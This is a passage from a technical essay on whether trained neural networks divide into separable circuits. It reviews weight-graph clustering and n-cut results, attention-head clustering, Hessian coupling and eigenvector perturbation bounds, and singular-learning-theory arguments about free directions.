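The rounding can produce a much worse division than the best one available. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing, where a simpler version of the algorithm cuts k edges although cutting two would balance the groups equally well. A low n-cut is therefore good evidence that a graph has clusters, because the algorithm has found an actual division with that value, but a high n-cut may only mean that the algorithm missed a better division.

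The algorithm is not specific to weights, and researchers have applied the same idea to correlations between activations, the curvature of the loss, and tokens that a model responds to in similar ways. The meaning of the clusters depends on what the edges measure, and for weights this is less clear than it seems.

Assumption 4, about the choice of graph and basis, is one problem. In the copying network from the first section, the best n-cut for two groups is 0 before the rotation. After the rotation, the second-smallest λ is 1, so no split has an n-cut below 1.

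Rescaling can also make a network look less clustered, without any rotation. Suppose the four neurons above form a chain, each in its own layer, and b and c are ReLU neurons. Rescaling b and c can change the weights from 4, 1, 4 to 2, 4, 2 without changing the output. The link between b and c is now the strongest, and the best n-cut rises from 0.22 to 1.

Depth also affects the score. If a network has an odd number m of weight matrices, each with the same total weight, cutting it through the middle matrix gives an n-cut of 2/m. For 51 matrices that is about 0.04, whatever the network has learned. An n-cut therefore means little unless one compares it with the n-cut of a similar network without the learned arrangement of weights.

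### Trained networks and shuffled ones

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and greyscale photographs (CIFAR-10). After ordinary training, they kept training while pruning until 90% of the weights were zero. They then split each network into four clusters and computed the n-cut.

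As a control, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix 320 times per network and clustered each result. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer, including the zeros, but arranges them randomly. They also trained networks with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training.

| Images | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
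|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of the trained networks were more clusterable than expected by chance. The exception was CIFAR-10 without dropout, where five of the ten networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffles.

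The clusters are weak in absolute terms, and Filan and colleagues describe the trained networks as "still rather monolithic". Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads outside it. This share is 50% for the MNIST networks without dropout and 43% for the most clusterable group, Fashion-MNIST with dropout. It is about 60% in networks with random initial weights and 11% in the four-neuron example.

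Dropout made the clusters much more distinct, although the researchers had expected it to blur them. They reasoned that since any neuron may drop out, a network should learn to spread its weight over many neurons. They did not settle why the opposite happened.

Pruning lowers the n-cut even when a network learns nothing. The researchers trained networks on random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn in the time given. Before pruning, the mean n-cut without dropout was 2.34, within the range of untrained networks. After pruning it was 2.09, but shuffling the pruned networks' weights gave 2.08, so sparsity explains the whole drop. Sparsity did not fully explain the clusterability of networks that had learned real images. They were more clusterable than their shuffles even when the shuffling moved only the nonzero weights and left the pattern of connections intact.

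Learning therefore seems to add some clustering, even when the task does not divide into parts. In a further experiment, the networks trained for longer on only 3,000 random images, and those without dropout memorised the labels. All ten of these were more clusterable than their shuffles, and their mean n-cut after pruning was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST without dropout. Random pixels with random labels have no natural subtasks, such as recognising sleeves or collars, so a low n-cut is poor evidence that a network has divided its task in a way a person would recognise.

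The results for two clusters also differed from those for four, seven and ten. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* that a successor study from the same year found that deep networks are often clusterable, and introduced two ways to make them more clusterable during training.

### Do the clusters have functions?

Neurons in a cluster may have nothing in common except their connections. Filan and colleagues first checked this by removing parts of clusters from a Fashion-MNIST network, where each part was the neurons of one cluster in one layer. They compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from separately removing 100 random sets of the same size from that layer. Some parts clearly mattered, but many were tiny or changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

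Hod and colleagues then tested this more thoroughly in 2021, on networks from small MLPs to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used importance and coherence as proxies for whether a group of neurons has a function. A group is important if removing it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same feature of the input. Casper, Hod and colleagues also studied clusterability and specialisation together in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*.

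They divided the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks into 32. They then compared the part of each cluster within a single layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer, and summarised the results in two ways.

The Fisher statistic detects whether unusually many parts rank near the top. It is the average of −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the rank of part i among its random groups, expressed as a fraction that is low for the most important parts. Parts that are no different from random groups give 0.98. The effect measure describes the typical part. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a part's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups. A part that scores the same as this mean contributes 1, and a part that scores half as much contributes 0.67.

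The table gives results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network at once. The column for one class shows whether removing a part harms performance on some classes much more than on others. The last column shows how strongly a single artificial image, optimised for the purpose, can excite all the neurons of a part together.

| Network | Importance, Fisher statistic | Importance, effect | One class, effect | Shared image, effect |
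|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

In all five networks, some clusters matter much more than random groups of neurons. But in three of them, the typical cluster matters less than a random group, so clustering seems to pick out a few important groups along with many less important ones.

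The evidence that clusters specialise in particular classes is weaker still. In every network in the table, removing part of a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did, so the clusters do not correspond to a "dog" module or a "truck" module. This doesn't conflict with Csordás and colleagues' finding that some weights matter for only one class, because they used masks to search for such weights directly, while the clustering algorithm had no information about classes.

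Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by their activations, grouping those whose activations rise and fall together over many images. Overall, they found no clear difference in quality between these clusters and those based on weights. One exception was the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where the effect measure for a shared image was 1.33 for clusters based on activations across the whole network, compared with 0.87 for those based on weights. This is perhaps to be expected, since neurons that respond to the same images should be easy to excite with one image.

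Redundancy could explain some of the positive results, because neurons that copy each other would have similar weights and activations and fall into one cluster. Hod and colleagues doubt that it explains all of them, because many of the measures improved when they retrained the VGG networks without dropout or the penalty on large weights, both of which encourage redundancy.

Clusters matched subtasks most clearly in a task with two separate inputs. The researchers placed two narrow digits side by side and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum. Almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. The double addition task that Csordás and colleagues tested fits the same pattern.

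### Attention heads that are active together

Attention heads are a natural choice of node in language models, but no single weight connects one head to another. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) therefore clustered heads by when they are active, then removed each proposed cluster to test whether the model depended on it.

Xu first records how sharply each head focuses on each of 2,000 texts, measured by the largest share of attention it gives to any one token. A head counts as "on" for the half of the texts where it focuses most sharply and "off" for the rest. Xu then fits an Ising model, a statistical model of on–off units in which each pair has its own coupling. The coupling measures how much one head's state helps to predict the other's once the states of all the remaining heads are known. Spectral clustering on the absolute values of the couplings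 then sorts the heads into groups.

Earlier work had labelled many heads by what they attend to, such as the previous token or the first token of the text. Xu tried between four and twelve clusters and kept the number that agreed best with these labels. Xu also used the labels in choosing which cluster to test, favouring clusters whose labelled heads were of one kind. The procedure therefore needs some prior knowledge of the heads' roles, although the later ablation does not use the labels.

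For each test, Xu set the outputs of the cluster's heads to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing five random sets of the same size. Removing a real circuit should raise the loss and lower both the model's accuracy and its score for the correct token. OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B are ordinary dense models, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many MLPs.

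| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random heads | Change in score of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated patterns | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, repeated patterns | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 |
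| OLMoE, natural text, where the cluster was found | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, other natural text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | +0.24 |

The five-head cluster in OLMo 1B looks the most like a module. Its heads are all in the first layer, are all labelled as attending mainly to the current token, and are coupled 5.8 times as strongly to each other as to other heads. Removing all 16 heads in the layer raised the loss by 1.78, and removing only these five raised it slightly more. Xu concludes that the five heads account for nearly all of the layer's contribution to this task.

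The statistical evidence is weaker than the description suggests. The loss is only 1.83 standard deviations above the mean for random heads, and that standard deviation comes from just five controls. An ordinary cluster would do more damage than all five one time in six. The model could also barely do the task before any heads were removed. It predicted the right token 1% of the time and had a loss of 9.47, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens.

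The cluster from natural text in the same model is more convincing. Removing it cut accuracy from 28% to 10%, while removing any of the random sets slightly lowered the loss. The cluster's effect on the loss measured 36 standard deviations, but Xu points out that this figure is due as much to the small spread among the random sets as to the size of the effect, which is smaller than in the first test.

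In Pythia 1B, removing the natural-text cluster hardly changed the loss, but accuracy fell from 28% to 21% and the score of the correct token fell sharply. Xu attributes the small change in loss to later layers partly making up for the missing heads. A test based on loss alone would have nearly missed this cluster.

In OLMoE, by contrast, the clusters agreed with the head labels no better than chance on natural text. Xu suspected that how heads work together depends on the route a text takes through the model, so he sorted the texts into four groups by route. In one group of 637 texts, agreement rose to 0.191, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten random divisions of the texts averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the result was 3.05 standard deviations above the random average.

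Removing the most isolated cluster found in this group of texts lowered the model's loss, and lowered it more on texts outside the group. Xu interprets this to mean that these heads mostly add noise, but add less of it on texts with a predictable route.

Two details make this failure less clear-cut. The 3.05 standard deviations apply to the agreement between the whole clustering and the labels, and only two of the 22 removed heads had a label, so the statistic does not show that this particular cluster was real. Removing the cluster also lowered the correct token's score by 1.52 on the original group of texts, which counts as damage by Xu's criteria, although accuracy hardly changed. Still, removing it lowered the loss everywhere, which makes it at least a poor candidate for a circuit that the model relies on.

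The clusters also depend on the text. In the same model, clusters found using repeated patterns had little in common with those found using natural text. The wiring graph is fixed after training, but the activity graph differs for each collection of inputs, so a cluster of active heads has a location in the model only relative to those inputs.

### Wired together, active together, or doing one job

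In a trained network, strong connections, shared activity and a common function can each occur without the others, but they are easy to confuse because an engineered module usually has all three. For example, two attention heads may be active together because both respond to the first token of a text, even if neither affects the other and they contribute to different predictions. Two neurons with a strong weight between them may belong to different computations if one passes many signals to the other.

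The 2021 study *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* used a deliberately simple network made of sub-networks and varied the number of connections between them. Three measures of functional specialisation all rose as the sub-networks became more separate. But specialisation required extremely sparse connections, and a network could have moderately high structural modularity with almost no functional modularity. The trained image classifiers are far from such extreme separation, since 43% or more of their clusters' edge weight leads outside the cluster.

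What a head attends to also does not always indicate its function. Xu followed heads through training and found that, early in the training of OLMo 1B, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token reduced accuracy even though they did not yet attend to it. Early in the training of Pythia 1B, removing heads that already focused sharply on the previous token did not hurt predictions.

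A network can also separate two functions without giving either its own neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) show this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They use a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damaging one part should impair task A but not task B, and damaging another part should do the reverse. They learn a matrix Q that re-expresses a network's activations as three blocks, one for each task and one for the rest. They then set one block to zero, convert the activations back with the inverse of Q, and measure the accuracy on both tasks.

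They applied this to recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They compared two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the softplus nonlinearity, a smooth relative of ReLU, assigning whole neurons to each task gave a dissociation score of 0.59, and allowing a rotation raised it to 0.73. With tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity, assigning whole neurons gave a score of 0.00, which rose to 0.08 after a search for a better assignment. Allowing a rotation raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47.

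No clustering algorithm could have found this separation in a graph of the tanh network's neurons. The two kinds of network may differ because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs. A network that stays in that range behaves much like a linear one, so keeping its computations on separate neurons would have little benefit.

Saha and colleagues found the same order in vision and language models. Whole neurons separated content from style, or syntax from meaning, much less well than general linear maps did. In these experiments they checked which images or sentences lie close together in each block rather than removing blocks, so the results concern what the activations represent, not what the model depends on.

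Their method requires researchers to specify in advance which two functions to separate, whereas clustering the wiring does not. The blocks their method finds are directions in activation space. More work would be needed to locate the two functions in parameter space, since the same weights may read from one block and write to the other.

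## Coupling, and when a spectrum can separate circuits

Researchers can look for circuits directly in parameter space instead of clustering neurons or activations. They change the weights, alone and together, measure how the loss responds, and look for groups of weights that affect it independently. This could in principle find circuits localised in directions as well as those localised in individual weights. Whether it works depends on how strongly the circuits are coupled and on how much their curvatures differ, although the difference in curvature is unrelated to modularity.

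### Coupling as a block of the Hessian

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss L, so that the gradient is zero. For a small change δ to the weights w,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The diagonal entries are the curvatures along single weights.

Now split the weights into groups A and B, and change the first by a and the second by b. The rise in the loss is

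½ aᵀH_AA a + ½ bᵀH_BB b + aᵀH_AB b.

The first two terms are the effects of each change alone. The last term, determined by the off-diagonal block H_AB, is the leading mixed term from the first section, and it must be small for assumption 3 to hold. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, measure the coupling between layers by the size of such blocks, both raw and normalised. For two weights with curvatures p and q and off-diagonal entry e, a simple normalised measure is e/√(pq), which lies between −1 and 1 at a minimum.

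If H_AB is zero, the Hessian is block-diagonal, and an eigenvector of H_AA, padded with zeros for the weights in B, is an eigenvector of the whole matrix. One can therefore choose every eigenvector to lie inside a single group, which is why one might hope that a spectral method could separate circuits.

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it. A common stand-in is the Fisher information,

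F = average of g gᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the log probability that the model gives to an output, and the average runs over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. For a small change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is about ½ δᵀFδ. The Fisher information therefore measures changes in behaviour and needs no correct answers. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh describe the standard split of the Hessian into a Gauss–Newton part, which needs only first derivatives of the network's outputs, and a residual. For a model that predicts probabilities and trains on their logarithm, the Gauss–Newton part equals the Fisher information. The residual averages to zero if the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the stand-in is best for models that fit their data well.

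There is a similar formula for changes away from a network's own outputs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the squared difference between the old and new outputs as the loss. Apart from a constant factor, its Hessian at the trained weights has the entries

H_ij = average over inputs of Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂wᵢ)(∂fₖ/∂wⱼ),

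where fₖ is output k. Two weights are uncoupled if they affect different outputs, if they never matter on the same input, or if their effects cancel out over the data.

Coupling depends on the data as well as on the network. Take the output y = a x₁ + b x₂. The weights a and b sit in separate branches, but their coupling is the average of x₁x₂ over the data, which may not be zero. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh show more generally that two branches with no path between them are coupled through any later part that receives both of their outputs, even if it only adds them. All heads and MLP layers in a transformer share the residual stream, so the architecture does little to prevent coupling.

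### Blocks that come from the architecture

Much of the block-diagonal pattern in a network's Hessian comes from the architecture, so the pattern is not by itself evidence of learned modules. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, computed the Hessians of small networks and found that they approach a block-diagonal form during training. Most blocks correspond to the incoming weights of one neuron, but in a transformer's query and key matrices, each block corresponds to the weights of one attention head. A learned circuit would normally include parts of several blocks.

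Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, found the Hessian blocks in untrained networks. A network with 8 hidden neurons and 100 output classes had 108 blocks at its random starting weights, one for each hidden or output neuron.

Most of this follows from simple arithmetic. In a single linear layer, output i depends only on row i of the weight matrix, so under squared error the rows do not interact. Hidden neurons do interact, because each one feeds every output. The coupling between two of them is a sum, over the outputs, of products of their outgoing weights. With random weights these products are negative as often as positive, so over C outputs the typical size of the sum grows like √C. The curvature inside one neuron's own block is a sum of squares and grows like C. The ratio of coupling to curvature therefore falls like 1/√C,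 the rate that Dong and colleagues proved for the hidden layer at random initial weights. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so their coupling should be weak relative to the curvature.

Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also contributed to the block-diagonal pattern by gradually erasing the patterns in the blocks that link different layers. It is not clear that this helps in finding circuits, because a Hessian with one block per head would put the two heads of an induction circuit in separate blocks, although neither can perform induction alone. Weakly coupled parameters can therefore belong to the same circuit. As with the n-cut, a block-diagonal pattern is evidence of learned modules only if it goes beyond what an untrained network of the same shape has.

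### How coupling turns the eigenvectors

Take two circuits, each reduced to a single direction in parameter space, with curvatures p and q and coupling e. The Hessian has the rows (p, e) and (e, q). Without coupling, the eigenvectors are the two circuits' own directions. With coupling, both turn by an angle t. Rotating the axes by t changes the off-diagonal entry to e cos 2t − ½(p − q) sin 2t, and setting this to zero gives

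tan 2t = 2e/(p − q).

The last column of the table is sin² t, the share of an eigenvector's squared length that falls on the wrong circuit.

| p | q | e | Turn | Share on the wrong circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 3° | 0.3% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 42° | 45% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 22.5° | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | any positive value | 45° | 50% |

The first two rows have the same coupling, but the eigenvectors nearly match the circuits in the first and are almost even mixtures of them in the second. The third row has a tenth of that coupling, yet its eigenvectors are still rotated much further away from the circuits than those in the first row. If the curvatures are equal, any nonzero coupling, however small, produces an even mixture.

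Davis and Kahan proved a general version of this in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a form that is easy to apply. Start with the block-diagonal matrix and add the off-diagonal blocks as a perturbation E. Then each eigenvector turns by an angle θ with

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/gap,

where ‖E‖ is the most that E can stretch any vector of length 1, and the gap is the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other one before the perturbation. For the first row of the table the bound is 0.11, and the true value is 0.055. For the second row it is 10, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens the gap to the strength of a signal and the perturbation to noise.

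The bound gives a guarantee only if the coupling is less than half the gap, and gaps in a large network's spectrum tend to be small. A million eigenvalues spread evenly between 0 and 100 would lie 0.0001 apart, so a coupling of 0.00005 would be too large. Real spectra are more crowded than that near zero. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes that earlier researchers found a large share of deep networks' eigenvalues there.

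Two refinements help somewhat. The theorem of Yu and colleagues also covers a run of neighbouring eigenvectors taken together, in which case only the gaps at the two ends of the run matter. A circuit whose curvatures were all far above those of every other circuit could therefore be separated as a group, even if its own directions were mixed with each other. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, prove a better bound for moderate gaps, which is efficient when the perturbation is uncorrelated with the original matrix. But in a trained network the couplings and the curvatures come from the same weights and data, so there is no general reason to expect them to be uncorrelated.

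### Importance is not membership

Even without coupling, eigenvalues do not sort directions into circuits. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) compares them to the stiffness of springs that hold a system near its best setting. A large eigenvalue means a small move in that direction worsens performance a lot. Since the Hessian is an average over the data, a circuit that matters on one input in a thousand has roughly a thousandth of the curvature it would have if it mattered equally on every input. The ranking of eigenvalues therefore reflects both how often the network uses a circuit and how much depends on it.

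Suppose circuit A has curvatures 8 and 2, circuit B has curvatures 5 and 1, and they are uncoupled. The sorted eigenvalues are 8, 5, 2 and 1, which alternate between the circuits. Finding that the first and third eigenvectors belong to the same circuit requires looking at which weights they involve. This is easy if each circuit has its own weights. If the circuits are localised in directions instead, every eigenvector may involve every weight, and then the eigenvalues and eigenvectors don't show which eigenvectors belong together.

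You cannot tell from the eigenvalues whether the weights are coupled. The matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) both have eigenvalues 10 and 1, although the weights are uncoupled in the first and strongly coupled in the second. Dong and colleagues point out more generally that a matrix's block structure can change while its eigenvalues stay the same, and its eigenvalues can change while its block structure stays the same.

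The Hessian of the loss is symmetric, so it is diagonal in the basis of its own eigenvectors. To second order, any network at a minimum therefore divides into as many uncoupled directions as it has weights, whether it is modular or not. Finding no coupling between the eigenvectors thus gives no evidence about circuits. Evidence of modules would have to come from somewhere else, for example from each eigenvector affecting only one behaviour, or from the directions remaining independent when the changes to the weights are large.

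The copying network from the first section shows what equal curvatures do. Give it two uncorrelated inputs with an average square of 1, use half the squared error as the loss, and start from the unrotated version, where both weight matrices are the identity. If the first matrix changes by A and the second by B, the output changes by about (A + B)x, and the loss rises by

½ Σ (A_ij + B_ij)², summed over the four positions in the matrix.

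Four directions are flat, since an opposite change in the second matrix cancels any change in the first. The other four have a curvature of 2. Two of these strengthen or weaken the copying of an input, and the other two leak an input into the wrong output. Because these four have the same eigenvalue, any four perpendicular directions in the space they span are equally valid eigenvectors. The set a computer returns need not match the two copying circuits, even though the circuits are completely uncoupled.

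Unequal inputs would only partly help. If input 1 had an average square of 4, the nonzero eigenvalues would be 8, 8, 2 and 2. This would separate the directions that read input 1 from those that read input 2, but copying and leaking would still be mixed.

### Where eigenvectors do show groups

People hope that a spectrum will reveal groups because it does so in some systems. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied such systems, which they called nearly decomposable and whose matrices have entries close to zero outside blocks along the diagonal. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010), which uses the theory to cluster data, explains that it was originally meant for economies. Each part of such an economy settles internally long before the whole does.

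Suppose there are four towns, two in each of two countries. After a year, a resident has a 49.5% chance of being in each town of the country they started in, including their original town, and a 0.5% chance of being in each foreign town. Population differences between two towns in the same country vanish within a year, while the difference between the countries shrinks by only 2%. The matrix of these probabilities has eigenvalues 1, 0.98, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 0.98 is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs show which towns share a country.

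This works because each row of probabilities adds up to 1, so every nearly closed group contributes an eigenvalue close to 1, and that eigenvalue is far from the rest if the group mixes quickly inside. The graph Laplacian in spectral clustering similarly has one eigenvalue near zero for each nearly separate cluster. A Hessian has no such rule, so a circuit can contribute any number of eigenvalues of any size.

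Courtois (1975) showed in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* that, even in the favourable case, the accuracy of the approximation depends on both the strongest coupling between the groups and properties of each group's own matrix, including how hard that matrix would be to decompose further.

### One function, many Hessians

Networks that compute the same function can have different Hessians. The smallest example is a network with two weights in series that outputs w₁w₂x and has x as its target. If the mean of x² is 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and every point with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The Hessian at such a point has the rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²).

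At (1, 1), both rows are (1, 1). The sharp direction has an eigenvalue of 2 and is shared equally between the two weights. At (10, 0.1), the rows are (0.01, 1) and (1, 100). The sharp direction has an eigenvalue of about 100, and 99.99% of its squared length lies along w₂. Both networks compute the same thing, and zeroing either weight destroys the computation in both. Yet someone who inspected only the second network might conclude that the computation was localised in one weight.

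The normalised coupling e/√(pq) is 1 at both points. Rescaling therefore changes the eigenvectors but not the normalised coupling between two given weights, which is a reason to measure coupling directly when the candidate groups are already known.

*Flatness is a False Friend* gives a similar example with three weights, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states that changing the parameters without changing the function can make the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large or small. Such changes also affect the Fisher information F, which becomes JᵀFJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the old weights with respect to the new ones. At a minimum, the Hessian follows the same rule. If J is a rotation, the eigenvalues stay the same and the eigenvectors turn with the axes, so the 45-degree rotation that hid the copying circuits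 from the wiring graph doesn't impair a spectral method. Rescaling a ReLU neuron is not a rotation, so it can distort a spectral method's results, as it did the n-cut's.

One of several repairs, used in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the magnitudes of the two corresponding weights. In the example, both rows of the resulting matrix are (1, 1) at both points. This repair does not remove the larger freedom in attention heads.

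A more general repair is to choose a metric G, a rule for measuring lengths and angles in parameter space, and let it change along with the parameters. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that using G to convert the Hessian H into a map from directions to directions, G⁻¹H, makes the eigenvalues independent of the parameterisation. *Flatness After All?* (2025) argues that the right choice of G depends on the purpose. The Fisher information F is an obvious candidate, but if the model fits so well that H equals F, then G⁻¹H is the identity matrix (leaving flat directions aside). Every eigenvalue is then 1, so the spectrum cannot separate circuits.

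### Free directions and the effective number of parameters

In the two-weight example, one can raise w₁ and lower w₂ without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call such a direction free, and they use free directions to argue that training should favour modular networks. If their argument holds, we have a reason to expect circuits to be weakly coupled.

The first step is to count how many parameters a network really uses. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter space near the trained weights where the loss is below ε. If V shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller, λ is called the learning coefficient. This term comes from singular learning theory, which studies models whose parameters are partly redundant. The effective parameter count is 2λ.

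With a single weight and the loss w², the allowed range runs from −√ε to √ε. V is then 2ε^½, λ is ½, and the weight counts as one parameter. A weight with no effect on the loss counts as zero. With the loss w⁴, the range shrinks only as ε^¼, so λ is ¼ and the weight counts as half a parameter. This weight would look free from the Hessian alone, because the loss has zero curvature at the minimum.

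Bushnaq and colleagues make two changes to adapt this to trained networks. First, they replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. This loss is always lowest at the network's actual weights, even if training stopped early, and it can distinguish different functions that make equally many mistakes. Second, they keep ε at a finite value, because a trained network contains noise that researchers don't want to interpret. They leave open how to choose this cutoff, but suggest basing it on the question at hand, for instance on how much networks trained from different random starts differ.

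The number of parameters a weight counts as depends on the loss cutoff. With the loss c²w² + w⁴ and c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The weight counts as half a parameter if the cutoff is far above 0.0002, and as a whole one if it is far below.

Free directions can also interfere with one another. If three weights have the loss w₁², changing w₂ and w₃, separately or together, doesn't affect the loss, and the settings with zero loss form a plane. If two weights have the loss w₁²w₂², changing either one alone from (0, 0) leaves the loss at 0, but changing both raises it. For example, the loss is 0 at (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but 0.0001 at (0.1, 0.1). The settings with zero loss form a cross, and the effective parameter count is 1, whereas two independent free directions would give 0.

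At (0, 0) every entry of the second Hessian is zero, including the off-diagonal one, so the two weights are uncoupled by the definition above. Yet how far each weight can move without changing the loss still depends on the value of the other. This coupling appears only in the fourth-order term, so no method based on the Hessian at that point can detect it.

### Why modules might have more freedom

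Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it with each data point. The total probability around a solution falls roughly as n^−λ, where n is the number of data points and λ is half the solution's effective number of parameters. Among solutions with the same loss, one with one fewer effective parameter is therefore favoured by a factor of about √n, or 1,000 for a million data points. Gradient descent works differently, but if it has a similar bias, whatever creates free directions should be common in trained networks.

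Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of free directions inside a network, which they do not regard as a complete list.

- Activations in a layer may be linearly dependent over the data. If two neurons always have the same activation, weight can move from one to the other without any effect, separately for every neuron in the next layer.
- The gradients that flow back into a layer may be linearly dependent in the same way.
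- ReLU neurons may switch on and off on exactly the same inputs. They then act as a linear block, and some of the freedom to mix neurons, which a ReLU normally removes, comes back.

They also show that, for the first and third sources, one can rewrite a network with at least one fewer interaction between variables in neighbouring layers for each effective parameter that the freedom removes. So redundant weights can make a network look more densely connected than its computation is.

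If a network consists of two modules with separate inputs, separate outputs and no links, a free direction inside module 1 cannot interfere with one inside module 2, so the network's number of free directions is the sum of the modules' numbers. This can change if module 2 takes input from a neuron h in module 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a mediating variable. Doubling h's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights inside module 1 previously had no effect, but now it doubles what module 2 receives from h. Only the free directions of module 1 that leave every mediating variable unchanged are sure not to interfere with module 2, so each additional mediating variable tends to reduce the number of free directions.

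How much it costs depends on the strength w of the link. A change in h affects the loss through the link in proportion to w², so a link weaker than √ε is invisible at the cutoff ε. Between √ε and 1, the number of free directions that a link removes is proportional to

1 − 2 log w/log ε.

This is 0 at w = √ε and 1 at w = 1. Several weak links to different mediating variables then do as much harm as one strong link of strength w_B if

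log(w_B/√ε) = log(w₁/√ε) + log(w₂/√ε) + …

With ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01. A link of 0.1 is ten times that and a link of 1 is a hundred times. The logarithmic rule counts each link by the logarithm of this ratio, so two links of 0.1 count as much as one link of 1. The n-cut adds the weights and would count the two links as 0.2. Under the logarithmic rule, modules should communicate through a few strong links rather than many weak ones. Bushnaq and colleagues propose to look for circuits by dividing the network so that the sum of these logarithms over the cut links is as small as possible. The answer again depends on the cutoff. At ε = 0.01, a link of 0.1 counts as zero, so two modules joined only by such links would count as fully separate.

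They acknowledge a large gap in the argument, which is that all the counting holds the links between the modules fixed. In the example, doubling h's incoming weights, halving its outgoing weights and halving the link to module 2 would make the direction free again. They have not worked out how much freedom such changes add, so they cannot conclude that better separated networks reliably have fewer effective parameters. There may also be far more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with a low loss. They also expect that mediating variables rarely constrain the network independently and equally, as the logarithmic rule assumes.

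The remaining claim is that modularity should help, other things being equal. Filan and colleagues' shuffling experiments fit this claim only loosely. The same bias towards few effective parameters could equally favour a network that reuses one computation for many tasks, which would make circuits harder to separate.

### A basis built from the curvature

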